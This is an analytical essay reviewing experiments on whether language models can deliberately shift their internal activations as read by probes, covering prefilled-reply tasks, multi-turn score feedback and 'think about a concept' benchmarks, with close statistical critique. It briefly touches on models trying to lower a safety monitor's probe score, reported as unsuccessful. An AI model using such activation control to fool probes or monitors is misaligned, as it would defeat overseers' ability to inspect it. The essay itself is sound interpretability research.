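In implicit control, Ji-An and colleagues tell the model to imitate a label, then prefill its reply with a random scenario so that it can't succeed by choosing to write about kindness. The projection still shifts as requested along some probe directions, but much less than when the model writes its own sentence.

Aoki and colleagues doubt that this removes the problem. A model that has just been told to write a kind sentence may still be preparing one while it processes someone else's words, and the probe could be detecting that preparation.

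### How the instruction reaches the sentence

Take one prompt with 256 labelled examples and a fixed final sentence, and change only the digit in the instruction. Everything up to the digit is identical in both versions, and attention can carry the difference into the fixed sentence that follows. At each layer, attention adds a weighted sum to token $i$:

$$A_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \, V h_j$$

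Here $h_j$ is the vector of token $j$ from the layer below, $V$ is a matrix fixed in training, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. (A real layer computes many such sums in parallel.) The weights depend on how well the vectors of tokens $i$ and $j$ match, so a few earlier tokens can get most of the weight and the rest almost none.

In the first layer, attention can copy the requested digit into the fixed sentence's activations, but nothing yet connects that "1" to kindness. In the same layer, attention can copy information from some of the words in each example to the label that follows it. From the second layer on, attention can match the requested digit to the labels with the same digit and copy their information into the fixed sentence's activations. If the matching examples are about kindness, those activations move slightly in the kindness direction. A real model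 probably needs more layers than this, and may first collect the information at the instruction's tokens.

Ji-An and colleagues found shifts close to zero in early layers, and suggest that these layers may fail to process the instruction or to carry it out. In the first layer, the lowest they tested, the design makes this result nearly inevitable, because one round of attention isn't enough to connect the digit with the sentences it labels, and swapping the digits between runs cancels any effect of the digit itself.

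### Smaller shifts

The shift varied across directions and models much as it did under explicit control. It was generally larger in deeper layers and larger models, and larger in Llama 3 than in Qwen 2.5 at similar size and relative depth. Projections onto late principal components again shifted little.

However, comparing *d* between the two tasks exaggerates the difference, because *d* divides the shift by the standard deviation within each group, which is larger in implicit control. Suppose kind sentences have an average projection of 1 and cruel ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. A model that writes a kind sentence for one label and a cruel one for the other gets a *d* of 2 / 0.5 = 4. In implicit control, kind and cruel scenarios appear under both instructions, so the standard deviation under each instruction is about 1.1. If the instruction moves every scenario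 by 0.5, *d* is 0.45, about a ninth of its value in the first task, even though the shift is a quarter as large.

The mixture of scenarios also makes small effects hard to detect. With 100 sentences under each instruction, a *d* of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.58. Ji-An and colleagues treat the two sets of projections as independent groups. Running the same sentences under both instructions and averaging the differences would remove most of the variation between sentences. If the differences had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the interval would be 0.22 to 0.38. A small *d* in this task can therefore reflect a consistent change.

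### The build-up across layers

In the layer-by-layer analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, the implicit shift, like the shift in free writing, increased up to the layer the direction came from and then levelled off. The direction from layer 1 was the exception, which makes sense because there was hardly any shift at layer 1 for later layers to preserve.

The gradual growth suggests that many layers contribute, as expected if attention keeps drawing on the instruction and the examples. It doesn't show whether those layers are adjusting the projection or just adding information about kindness.

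The implicit shift also drops sharply at the last layer, and Ji-An and colleagues again suspect erasure. But a lower *d* doesn't require anything to be erased. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average projections under the two instructions and $s$ their spread before the last layer. If the last layer adds unrelated variation with standard deviation $u$, then

$$d = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s^2 + u^2}}$$

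With $\Delta$ = 0.4, $s$ = 1 and $u$ = 3, *d* falls from 0.4 to 0.13 while the difference between the averages stays at 0.4. If the last layer erased that difference, its own contribution would differ between the instructions and offset the existing difference. The researchers could check this by projecting that contribution separately.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drop in some of Anthropic's Claude models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, when they are told to think about a named word while writing an unrelated sentence. The word's representation is back at its baseline by the final layer, so it has practically no effect on the output. Neither an unrelated word nor a general leaning towards kindness helps the last layer much to predict the next token of a fixed sentence. So the models may really be removing the signal in both cases,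 but Ji-An and colleagues' phrase "actively erasing the control signals" suggests a mechanism aimed at control, for which there is no evidence yet.

### The sentence the model was going to write

The prompt is the same as in explicit control up to the first word of the reply, and in explicit control the right response is to write a suitable sentence. The prompt contains no instruction to change how the model processes a given sentence, and no mention that the researchers will supply the reply.

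Aoki and colleagues argue that the model is therefore likely to plan a reply that fits the examples, and that prefilling a sentence doesn't stop it from doing so. The activations at the prefilled tokens can then reflect the planned sentence as well as the prefilled one. A plan to write about kindness would raise the morality projection even on a sentence about theft. They offer this as a possible explanation and do not test it on the original task.

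Other research makes it plausible. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. A chat model chose the same topic far more often than the base model, the version before chat training. G. and Lindsey then prefilled the start of an answer about a particular topic, such as haggis. In all eight cases, the chat model was less certain about the words that followed when the prompt had left the topic open than when it had asked for that topic. The base model showed the reverse. They conclude that the chat model had already committed to a topic, and that the prefilled text conflicted with it.

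They also had Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models in Ji-An and colleagues' experiments, judge whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. For five topics on which the model reliably detected short prefills, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the information stored at the user's message, which later tokens read, with the corresponding information from a prompt that asked for the prefilled topic. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. G. and Lindsey take this as evidence that the model stores its intention at the user's tokens and compares it with the reply.

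However, the replacement changes more than an intention, because the user's tokens also contain the question. The model may have processed the answer as a reply to someone who had asked about haggis. The model's detection before the replacement is better evidence of a plan, because haggis is a good answer to a request for any food. But the model might have flagged haggis as an unusual choice without having settled on another food.

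Planning could also explain why larger models show larger shifts. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme word of a couplet's second line from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appears. The advantage of probing at the line break rather than at the first token of the new line grew with model size in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Looking ahead is unusually useful for rhyming, and an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. But if a larger model prepares its replies in more detail, it would also carry more of that preparation into a prefilled sentence.

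The projection could shift without a plan, simply because the sentence's tokens attend to the matching examples and take in some of what those examples are about. Similarly, a person who has just read twenty stories about kindness may find a neutral story warmer without intending to write anything. The digit in the instruction would then serve to point to one group of examples.

### Does a plan count as control?

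Whether planning counts as control depends partly on what we would count as control in a person. As an example of human neurofeedback, Ji-An and colleagues describe someone who lowers a fear score by imagining lovely spiders. We would call that control, even though the person is thinking about spiders and knows nothing about the neurons involved. By this standard, a model that shifts its projection by preparing a kind sentence also controls its activations.

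One difference is that the person is trying to change the score, while the model's task is to write a sentence, and the shift on the researchers' sentence may be a by-product. Someone preparing a wedding speech while filling in a tax form probably has different brain activity from someone only filling in the form, but we wouldn't normally say they are controlling their brain activity.

To plan a kind sentence, a model only has to detect what the sentences with the requested label have in common. It needs no information about its projection, so a shift that comes from planning isn't evidence of privileged access.

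A model may not be able to report its plan either, even when the plan affects its activations. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) found that activations encode features of a reply before the model has written it. But when asked to predict the length of their replies, base models gave answers almost unrelated to the actual lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better.

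### Telling a plan from an adjustment

One way to separate the explanations is to use a target direction that doesn't correspond to anything a model could write about, so that planning a sentence on the rewarded topic can't help. Of the directions Ji-An and colleagues used, late principal components come closest to this, and the results for them are what the planning explanation predicts. In implicit control, average precision was above 1 for the targets up to component 32 but not for components 128 and 512, in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

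Limited access predicts the same failure, because the labels for late components are hard to learn, and a model that hasn't learned them can't deliberately shift its activations in the right direction. Success on such a direction would therefore be strong evidence against planning, but failure would be weak evidence either way unless the model can at least report the labels.

The side effects of a shift may be more informative. If the model is preparing a sentence, the implicit shift should resemble a weaker version of the shift that the finished sentence would produce, including its effects on other components. If the model instead adjusts the projection directly, it could do so without changing other components, and implicit control might then be more precise than free writing, where the words shift other components too. Ji-An and colleagues found that implicit control was less precise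 throughout.

Part of that loss comes from noise. If free writing moves the target by 0.9 and every other component by 0.3, its precision is about 3. If implicit control produces exactly a third of each shift, the true precision stays the same, but with 100 sentences per instruction, random error inflates the small off-target shifts enough to reduce the measured precision to about 2.2. Comparing the signed shifts on all 512 components between the two tasks would be a better test, and the experiments have already produced the data for it.

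Ji-An and colleagues average the projection over the whole sentence, but another test would measure it at each token. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, probes predicted features of the coming reply well at its start, less well in the middle, and better again towards the end, as the text made those features clearer. A prefilled sentence doesn't lead towards the planned one, so the late improvement should be missing. If planning causes the shift, the shift should be largest at the first few words and fade as the sentence departs from the plan. A shift that stayed constant to the last word would be harder to explain by planning. Fading would be weaker evidence for planning than a constant shift would be against it, because the words of the fixed sentence also compete with the instruction for attention.

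The simplest remedy is to tell the model in advance what its reply will be. Aoki and colleagues instruct the model to output a specified sentence, which it then writes itself, so the sentence it plans is also the one they measure. They argue that fixing the words doesn't make control impossible, since people in decoded neurofeedback also look at a fixed stimulus and still learn to change their brain activity.

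Baldelli and colleagues found small shifts in three of ten models. They both announced the sentence and prefilled it, so a plan to write something else is unlikely to explain the shifts. The shifts appeared mostly two thirds of the way through the layers and hardly at all one third of the way through. The researchers leave open what causes them.

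## Raising or lowering a score over repeated turns

A person in a neurofeedback experiment tries something, sees how the signal changes and tries again. Ji-An et al. gave their models one attempt and no score for it. Aoki et al. and Baldelli et al. came closer to the human procedure. In their sessions, a model replies with the same sentence for dozens of turns and receives a new score after each one. The prompt contains no labelled sentences to imitate, and it specifies the reply in advance, which removes any reason to plan a different one.

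### Learning from a number

Language models can learn from numerical scores when they are free to change what they write. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models all their earlier attempts at a task with a numerical reward for each, and the attempts improved as the list grew. A model given this list can compare its high-scoring answers with its low-scoring ones.

With a fixed sentence, the list repeats the same line with different scores after it. A turn that scored 62 differs from one that scored 58 only in its place in the conversation and in its activations. To do better on purpose, the model would have to connect each score with the activations that produced it.

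Attention could in principle let a model control its score even when the words it repeats are fixed. The tokens of a score can collect information about the activations of the repetition just before it. If the next repetition attends mostly to high scores, it takes in some of what the high-scoring turns had in common, and its projection may rise. Neither study looked for such a mechanism.

### Fifty turns of the same sentence

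Aoki and colleagues ask the model to play a game in which it must get the highest score it can while replying only with one given sentence. After each reply, they send a number between 0 and 100 but don't tell the model what it measures. The game lasts 50 turns.

The score comes from a probe that reads the activations at one layer, averaged over the reply. The researchers trained probes for sentiment on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for moral acceptability on scenarios from ETHICS, and for truth on factual statements from True-False. They tested five layers, from the first to the last, in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

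Three kinds of session use the same sentence. In the first, the score rises with the probe's output, which rewards label 1 (positive sentiment in the film reviews). In the second, the score falls as the output rises, which rewards label 0. In the third, the score rewards neither label. The model's goal is always a high score, so if it controls its activations, the probe's output should end higher in the first kind of session than in the second.

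This design removes the cue that made the original task easy to solve from the text. An observer who reads the conversation sees the same sentence repeated with a series of scores, and can't tell from these whether the score rewards positive sentiment, negative sentiment or something else.

To train each probe, the researchers had the model repeat 100 sentences for 50 turns while it received random scores. This setting matters because activations late in a repetitive game may differ from those for a sentence on its own. They trained on 80 of the sentences and tested on the other 20, where accuracy was high, especially in the middle layers. A less accurate probe in another layer would weaken the claim that the score measures sentiment or morality, but it would still define a fixed direction, so researchers could still test whether the model can shift its activations along it.

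The models wrote out the sentence themselves and copied it exactly in 93.7% of replies. In the rest, they could have shifted their scores by the old method of changing the words. This probably doesn't explain much, because Qwen3-8B, which moved its scores most consistently, also followed the instruction to copy most closely, reproducing 99.6% of the ETHICS sentences exactly.

As a second measure, the researchers asked the model to classify the sentence as positive or negative, acceptable or unacceptable, or true or false. A large enough shift in the activations might change the answer.

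### Forty-five significant results

Aoki and colleagues ran 120 tests, one for each combination of three datasets, four models, five depths and two measures. Each test checked whether the measure was higher at the last turn when the scores rewarded label 1 than when they rewarded label 0. After correction for the number of tests, 45 differences were significant. The correction aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results to at most 5%, or about two of the 45.

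Each cell below covers ten tests.

| Model | Sentiment | Morality | Truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 30 |
| All models | 24 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 45 of 120 |

Of the successes, 24 were on the probe's output and 21 on the model's answers. The larger Llama did no better than the smaller one, and the larger Qwen did much worse.

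Aoki and colleagues conclude in their ICML abstract that the models "do not demonstrate control" over privileged representations. In a later version they write that the models don't demonstrate *reliable* control, which fits the results better. The feedback clearly had some effect, since 45 results were significant when at most a handful would be expected by chance, and Qwen3-8B responded as instructed in nine of ten tests on sentiment.

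The claim of "no reliable control" is better supported, and the failed tests support it more than Aoki and colleagues point out. Their tests were one-sided, so a shift in the wrong direction could never count as significant, but it would give a p-value close to 1. At least 11 of the 60 tests on the probe's output gave p-values of 0.995 or higher, so a test for the opposite effect would have given 0.005 or lower. Chance alone would produce about 0.3 such results in 60 tests. Even Qwen3-8B's activations shifted the wrong way on all three datasets at the second of the five depths, about a quarter of the way through its layers. The activations therefore responded to the feedback in more than half of the 60 tests, but in nearly a third of those cases they moved away from the reward.

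The effect sizes that Aoki and colleagues also point to, all below 0.5, are weaker support than they seem, because Cohen's *d* is calculated from the spread across all the sentences, including the difference between positive and negative ones. If half the sentences have a probe output of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.4. Raising every output by 0.04 would then give a *d* of only 0.1, even though the effect would be perfectly consistent. A *d* just under 0.5 would mean a shift of almost 0.2, which is a lot for a sentence whose words haven't changed. Cohen's *h*, the corresponding measure for the models' answers, also stayed below 0.5, but it would do so even if "positive" answers rose from 50% to 73%.

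The researchers then repeated the experiment and told the models that the score came from a trained probe on their internal activations. This made little difference, with 38 significant results instead of 45. They were again mostly for sentiment (24 of 40) and Qwen3-8B (18 of 30), and *d* was at most 0.25. The prompt still didn't mention which property the probe detected, so the models weren't told what would raise the score.

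### Cancelling the drift

A score can move over a long session even if the model isn't trying to move it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The false answers now projected further along the "factual" direction than the true ones. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way. When they replayed conversations written in advance, such as one about whether the model was conscious, answers about that topic also flipped, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. A conversation that repeats one sentence varies much less and would probably cause less drift, but the effects in the repeated-sentence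 experiments are small enough for a little drift to matter.

If we compared a session with its own first turn, we would count all of this as control. Aoki and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two sessions of the same length with opposite rewards. Baldelli and colleagues combine the same idea with the random-score sessions from their free-writing experiment.

In their fixed-sentence experiment, they told the model to reply with exactly the given sentence and to make its score as high or as low as possible. They prefilled the sentence every time, so the model couldn't get a word wrong. They used 40 sentences and 30 turns per session, and tested ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, from five developers. The scores came from the same 42 readouts as before.

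Each sentence and readout requires four sessions: one with real scores and one with random scores for each goal. If $r$ is the readout at a given turn, the objective difference is

$$D = \left(r^{\text{high}}_{\text{real}} - r^{\text{high}}_{\text{random}}\right) - \left(r^{\text{low}}_{\text{real}} - r^{\text{low}}_{\text{random}}\right)$$

The invented numbers below show what this removes. Every session starts at 50. The longer conversation adds 12 points to all four sessions, and the wording of the "high" goal adds 3 wherever it appears. Real scores lower the readout by 4 points compared with random ones, perhaps because real scores fluctuate less. The model can control the readout only when the scores are real, and this control moves it 1 point towards the goal.

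| Goal | Scores | Length | Wording | Real scores | Control | Final readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Real | +12 | +3 | −4 | +1 | 62 |
| High | Random | +12 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Low | Real | +12 | 0 | −4 | −1 | 57 |
| Low | Random | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 |

In the "high" sessions, the model's readout was 3 points lower with real scores than with random ones, so those sessions alone would suggest that it failed. In the "low" sessions, the readout was 5 points lower, which overstates its success. The objective difference is −3 − (−5) = 2, which matches the two points of control because the subtraction removes anything that affects both goals equally. Baldelli and colleagues also needed this subtraction in their experiments, because real feedback shifted the readouts of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B in the same direction under both goals.

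### Small shifts in three models

At turn 30, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest average objective difference, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at only 0.4. The other seven models were all within 0.2 points of zero. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the first three have a small but consistent degree of control over their activations.

The objective difference of 1.8 points is very small. It adds up the shifts under both goals, so the shift is about 0.9 points per goal. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote its own sentences, it moved its scores by about 11 points per goal, twelve times as much. Gemma's shift shrank from 24 points to 0.2.

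However, the average of 1.8 points over 42 readouts may hide larger effects on particular readouts. The readouts taken a third of the way through the layers barely moved. If the whole effect came from the 19 readouts taken two thirds of the way through, those would have moved by about 4 points on average. The confidence intervals show that the result would probably hold for other sentences, but they don't show whether it would hold for other directions, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the 40 sentences while keeping the readouts the same.

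The evidence is better for the two Qwen models than for Gemma. Their effect appeared within the first few turns and lasted to the end, whereas Gemma's became distinguishable from zero only in the last turns. If none of the ten models had any control and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten 95% confidence intervals would still lie entirely above zero at a given turn about 22% of the time. One small, late effect is therefore unsurprising, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for three effects, two of them sustained.

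In half the sessions, the researchers again described the readout to the model. The description didn't change the effect in the two Qwen models, so they probably weren't relying on it. Gemma's effect at turn 30 was visible only in the sessions with a description.

The effect appears early in the Qwen models, which is a little odd for a skill learned from feedback. A handful of scores gives very little information about a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a model learning by trial and error should improve gradually. Since the effect appears quickly and then persists, it could be learning that soon reaches its limit, but it could also be a direct reaction to the scores.

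Baldelli and colleagues also found no model that learned to lower a safety monitor's score.

### Two studies with different yardsticks

| | Aoki and colleagues | Baldelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4, with 8 to 70 billion parameters | 10, with 9 to 32 billion parameters |
| Turns | 50 | 30 |
| Fixed sentence | Model writes it, with 93.7% exact copies | Researchers prefill it |
| Source of the score | Probes for sentiment, morality and truth | 42 readouts, mostly without a clear meaning |
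| Goal | Always a high score | High or low score |
| Comparison | Rewarding label 1 or label 0 | Real or random scores, under both goals |
| Result | 45 of 120 tests significant, effect sizes below 0.5 | 3 of 10 models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points |

Both groups found small effects in a minority of cases, although one concluded that there was no reliable control and the other that three models had control. Qwen3-32B, the only model in both studies, had the fewest significant results in the first and no effect in the second.

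The studies also use different criteria for success. Aoki and colleagues look for an effect that holds across models and properties, while Baldelli and colleagues look for one that survives averaging over many readouts within one model. A model could fail the second test while doing well on sentiment, because only two of the 42 readouts are sentiment probes, one at each depth. If a model shifted both by 4 points and nothing else, its average would be 0.19, placing it among the seven models that stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Some of those seven could therefore have succeeded mainly on sentiment, the pattern Aoki and colleagues found.

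### Could the numbers move the activations by themselves?

Both groups treat a shift in the rewarded direction as evidence of control. Aoki and colleagues describe success on their task as sufficient to show privileged access, though failure wouldn't rule it out. But the score is also information about how well the model is doing. A model that keeps getting 90 in a game it is supposed to win may have different activations from one that keeps getting 10, even if neither is trying to change them.

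Research on other tasks makes this plausible. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they changed only a number in a message, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had just taken, the projections onto these directions changed too. In a programming task with nearly impossible tests, the projection onto the "desperate" direction rose as the model's attempts failed and fell when a solution passed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B solve simple reward tasks in its prompt. They found signals in the residual stream that closely matched temporal-difference errors, which measure how much better or worse things turn out than expected.

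None of these researchers tested repeated sentences, so the following is a hypothesis. If success makes activations slightly more positive in sentiment and failure makes them slightly more negative, a sentiment probe would pick up how the game is going as well as the sentence's own sentiment.

On the simplest scoring rule, a cheerful sentence with a usual probe output of 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 scores about 90 when positive sentiment is rewarded and about 10 when negative sentiment is rewarded. Because high scores make the model's activations more positive, the probe's output ends up higher in the session that rewards positive sentiment, which looks just like control. A gloomy sentence with a usual output of 10 gets its high score when negative sentiment is rewarded. That score also makes the activations more positive, so the output moves away from what is being rewarded.

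If each point above or below 50 shifts the output by $k$ points, the difference between the two sessions for a sentence with a usual output of $p$ is

$$k(p - 50) - k\big((100 - p) - 50\big) = 2k(p - 50)$$

With $k$ = 0.05, the cheerful sentence gives +4 and the gloomy one −4, so a balanced set of sentences cancels the effect, but only if their outputs average exactly 50. If repetition pushes the average up to 60, the model falsely appears to have 1 point of control, and if it pushes the average down to 40, the model appears to move 1 point the wrong way. This confound could produce both the successes and the reversals that Aoki and colleagues found, and it would fit the concentration in sentiment.

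Their results at the first layer are more direct evidence that numbers alone can do this. Attention in the first layer can read only the bare tokens that came before, so it can copy information about the earlier scores into the sentence, but it can't use the activations that produced those scores because no layer has computed them yet. A shift at this layer can't come from a model that has learned how its activations relate to the score. Yet 4 of the 12 tests on the probe's output there were significant in the rewarded direction, 3 of them for truth, and Qwen3-32B shifted strongly in the wrong direction on morality. Inexact copies of the sentence might contribute a little, but the digits are the obvious source. If digits can produce a significant result at the first layer, a significant result at a higher layer isn't enough to show control.

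Baldelli and colleagues deal with this part of the problem by always displaying the readout itself and changing the goal instead of the scoring rule. A sentence with a readout of 70 gets scores around 70 whether the model is aiming high or low, so the effect of seeing "70" is the same in both cases and cancels out of the objective difference. The readouts a third of the way through the layers hardly moved, as one would expect if the digits no longer mattered.

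The effects of success and failure don't cancel out here, because a score of 70 is a success for a model trying to score high and a failure for one trying to score low. The same formula applies, with $p$ now the sentence's usual readout. With $k$ = 0.05, an average readout of 68 would produce an objective difference of 1.8 without any control by the model. Using 42 readouts makes this less likely. Success might well raise a sentiment readout, but there is no particular reason for it to push a random mixture of late principal components in the direction the sentence already leans. Over many such readouts, false gains and false losses should largely cancel. I would therefore take the shifts in the two Qwen models more seriously than a similar shift on a sentiment probe alone.

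As in the experiment on free writing, random scores may affect a model differently when it is aiming high than when it is aiming low. Baldelli and colleagues saw some readouts drift slightly, both with and against the instructions, so they trust only effects that are large, last over many turns and survive averaging. By that standard, an effect of 1.8 points is sustained but not obviously large.

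Researchers who work with people have methods for both problems. *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback*, a review of one brain-imaging method, lists bidirectional regulation, in which participants learn to move the signal both up and down, as a possible control condition. The objective difference is a version of this control. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy for adults* uses sham feedback replayed from another participant, which also equalises the experience of success. This matters because people who believe they are doing well may stay more motivated and expect more from the training.

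Replaying scores is awkward with a language model. If the sentence is fixed and the model has no randomness, replaying a session's own scores reproduces the session, as Baldelli and colleagues point out. Scores from a different sentence would work, but they could reflect a different level of success. Replaying scores from a sentence with nearly the same usual readout would come closest to the human procedure.

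The researchers could also check this without new sessions by plotting each sentence's apparent control against its usual score. If success and failure cause the shifts, they should be positive for sentences that normally score above 50, close to zero for those near 50, and negative for those below it. These signs should be reversed for a readout that success lowers. A model that really controls its activations should move scores in the instructed direction wherever they start, and should have the most room to do so near 50.

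## Thinking about a named concept while copying a sentence

In the experiments with labels and scores, a model that failed may not have found the target direction, or may have found it but been unable to shift its activations along it. Naming the target removes the first difficulty. The researcher gives the model a sentence to copy, tells it to think about a concept such as bread while it writes, and measures how strongly its activations represent that concept.

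Most models' activations shift substantially under this instruction. But the instruction puts the word "bread" in the prompt, and attention to that word may be enough to cause the shift.

### Aquariums

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this experiment in his 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second condition, he told them not to think about the word. To find a direction for aquariums, he recorded each model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words. He then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at each token of the copied sentence.

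All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it slightly above baseline when told not to. The gap between the two conditions typically appeared in the second half of the layers, and it tended to be larger in older and less capable models. In Claude Opus 4.1, promising a reward ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded") worked about as well as a direct instruction.

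Lindsey also tested whether positive or negative wording near the word was enough to produce the gap, and it mostly wasn't. "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced little or no gap, and neither did a promise of reward if the *user* thought about aquariums. So the model responds to what it has been told to do. These controls are less informative about the effect of the word itself, because mentioning it could raise the representation equally in both versions and leave no gap.

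He writes that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness. He also thinks that, as in Ji-An and colleagues' design, the shift could come from the model preparing to write about the topic. However, the prompt tells the model to write only the sentence, which should make such preparation less likely.

The effect is easy to reproduce. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* reports a weaker version in Google's model, and *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports it in 14 open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. The gap showed no clear trend with model size.

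### A benchmark with six measures

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) developed the experiment into the Activation Controllability Benchmark in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, and ran it on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. The model copies one of 50 neutral sentences, such as "A bright kite drifted slowly across the empty park", and the prompt includes an instruction about one of ten concepts. The baseline prompt omits this instruction and doesn't mention the concept.

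They compute a concept direction at each layer in much the same way as Lindsey:

$$c = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{99}\sum_{w} h_w$$

Here $h_{\text{bread}}$ is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about bread", and the sum runs over 99 unrelated words in the same prompt. Subtracting their average removes what all such prompts have in common. The projection at token $t$ of the copied sentence is then

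$$p_t = h_t \cdot \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert} = \lVert h_t \rVert \cos(h_t, c)$$

and the researchers average it over the sentence.

A projection, unlike a cosine, grows with the length of the vector, so a vector of length 100 with a cosine of 0.02 has the same projection as one of length 80 with a cosine of 0.025. When Gemma 3 27B is told not to think about a concept, its late-layer activations still have a higher cosine with the concept's direction than at baseline, but they are also shorter, so the projection ends up near the baseline. Whether Gemma has suppressed the concept therefore depends on whether one uses the projection or the cosine.

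To express the size of an effect, Kowalski and colleagues mostly use

$$d' = \frac{\bar p_{\text{instruction}} - \bar p_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where $s_{\text{baseline}}$ is the standard deviation across the 50 sentences at baseline. If the baseline projection averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the instruction raises the average to 6, then $d'$ is 8. Values this large are common, partly because none of the neutral sentences is about bread and they probably differ little along the bread direction. A $d'$ of 8 means that the concept is clearly present, but not that the model represents it as strongly as it would when reading a recipe for a loaf.

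The table gives the six measures, with results for the model that came first and for one near the bottom.

| Measure | What it captures | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | How far "think about bread" raises the projection above baseline | 13.96 | 3.27 |
| Suppress | How far "do not think about bread" pushes it below baseline | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Dial Rank | Whether intensities 1 to 4 produce projections in the right order | 1.00 | 0.85 |
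| Temporal Control | Whether the concept is concentrated in the requested part of the sentence | 4.82 | 0.25 |
| Coverage | The Engage effect on the type of word where it is weakest | 3.42 | −0.54 |
| Layer Targeting | Whether the concept is concentrated at the requested layer | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Overall score | All six combined | 0.538 | 0.136 |

Dial Rank is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the levels are in perfect order and 0.8 if two neighbouring levels swap places. The other five are versions of $d'$.

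For the overall score $S$, the researchers convert each measure to a number $p_i$ that is 0.5 for no effect and 1 for full control, then take

$$S = 2\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5 p_6)^{1/6} - 1$$

For Engage, Temporal Control and Coverage, "full control" is set just above the best result among the 25 models, so $S$ partly compares each model with the others. $S$ also multiplies the measures, so one weak result lowers the whole score. A model with full control on four measures but no effect on Suppress and Layer Targeting would score only 0.59. Llama's 0.538 is therefore close to the most a model could get without those two abilities, which hardly any of the models have.

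### Raising, grading and suppressing a concept

Scores ranged from 0.059 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B and did not track model size. GLM 5.2, the largest model at 744 billion parameters, scored 0.271. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a post about the benchmark, reports that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families.

Nearly all the models could strengthen a concept on request. The Engage effect was above 2 in 22 of the 25 models. The exceptions were Gemma 4 31B at 1.38 and the two GPT-OSS models at 0.83 and 0.74. The GPT-OSS results are weak evidence of any ability, because the researchers take each model's best layer, and even a model with no control would tend to get a small positive value that way.

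Most models could also vary the strength of the representation, with an average Dial Rank above 0.8 in 14 of the 25. Numbers worked more reliably than adverbs. "Think intensely about bread" had inconsistent effects across models, and in Mistral Small 3.1 it made the representation weaker than plain "think about" did. Dial Rank uses only the order of the four projections, so a model can get a perfect score even if its projection barely changes from 1 to 4.

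Suppression was much weaker. "Do not think about bread" mostly returned the projection to about its baseline, the level it would have had if the prompt hadn't mentioned bread. Only Gemma 4 31B pushed it more than one standard deviation below baseline, and in six models it stayed slightly above baseline even at the best layer. Returning to baseline still counts as some suppression, since the word is in the prompt. The projection may also have little room to fall, because the activations for a sentence about a kite barely represent bread to begin with.

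Models had only rough control over when they represented the concept. They could concentrate it at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, and did best at the end. But when told to start after the fourth word or stop halfway, they missed the requested point by large margins, some early and some late. They also failed to restrict the concept to punctuation or adjectives. When not told where to concentrate it, they represented it most strongly on punctuation and on words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens carry little information of their own and so have room for the concept.

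No model could restrict the concept to a layer that the researchers named. The best result was 0.054 standard deviations. The task is hard because the residual stream is a running sum, so a concept added at one layer carries over into the next. The model would also have to identify which of its layers is number 20. Success would therefore be more interesting here than on the other measures, since attending to the words "bread" and "20" wouldn't be enough to locate layer 20.

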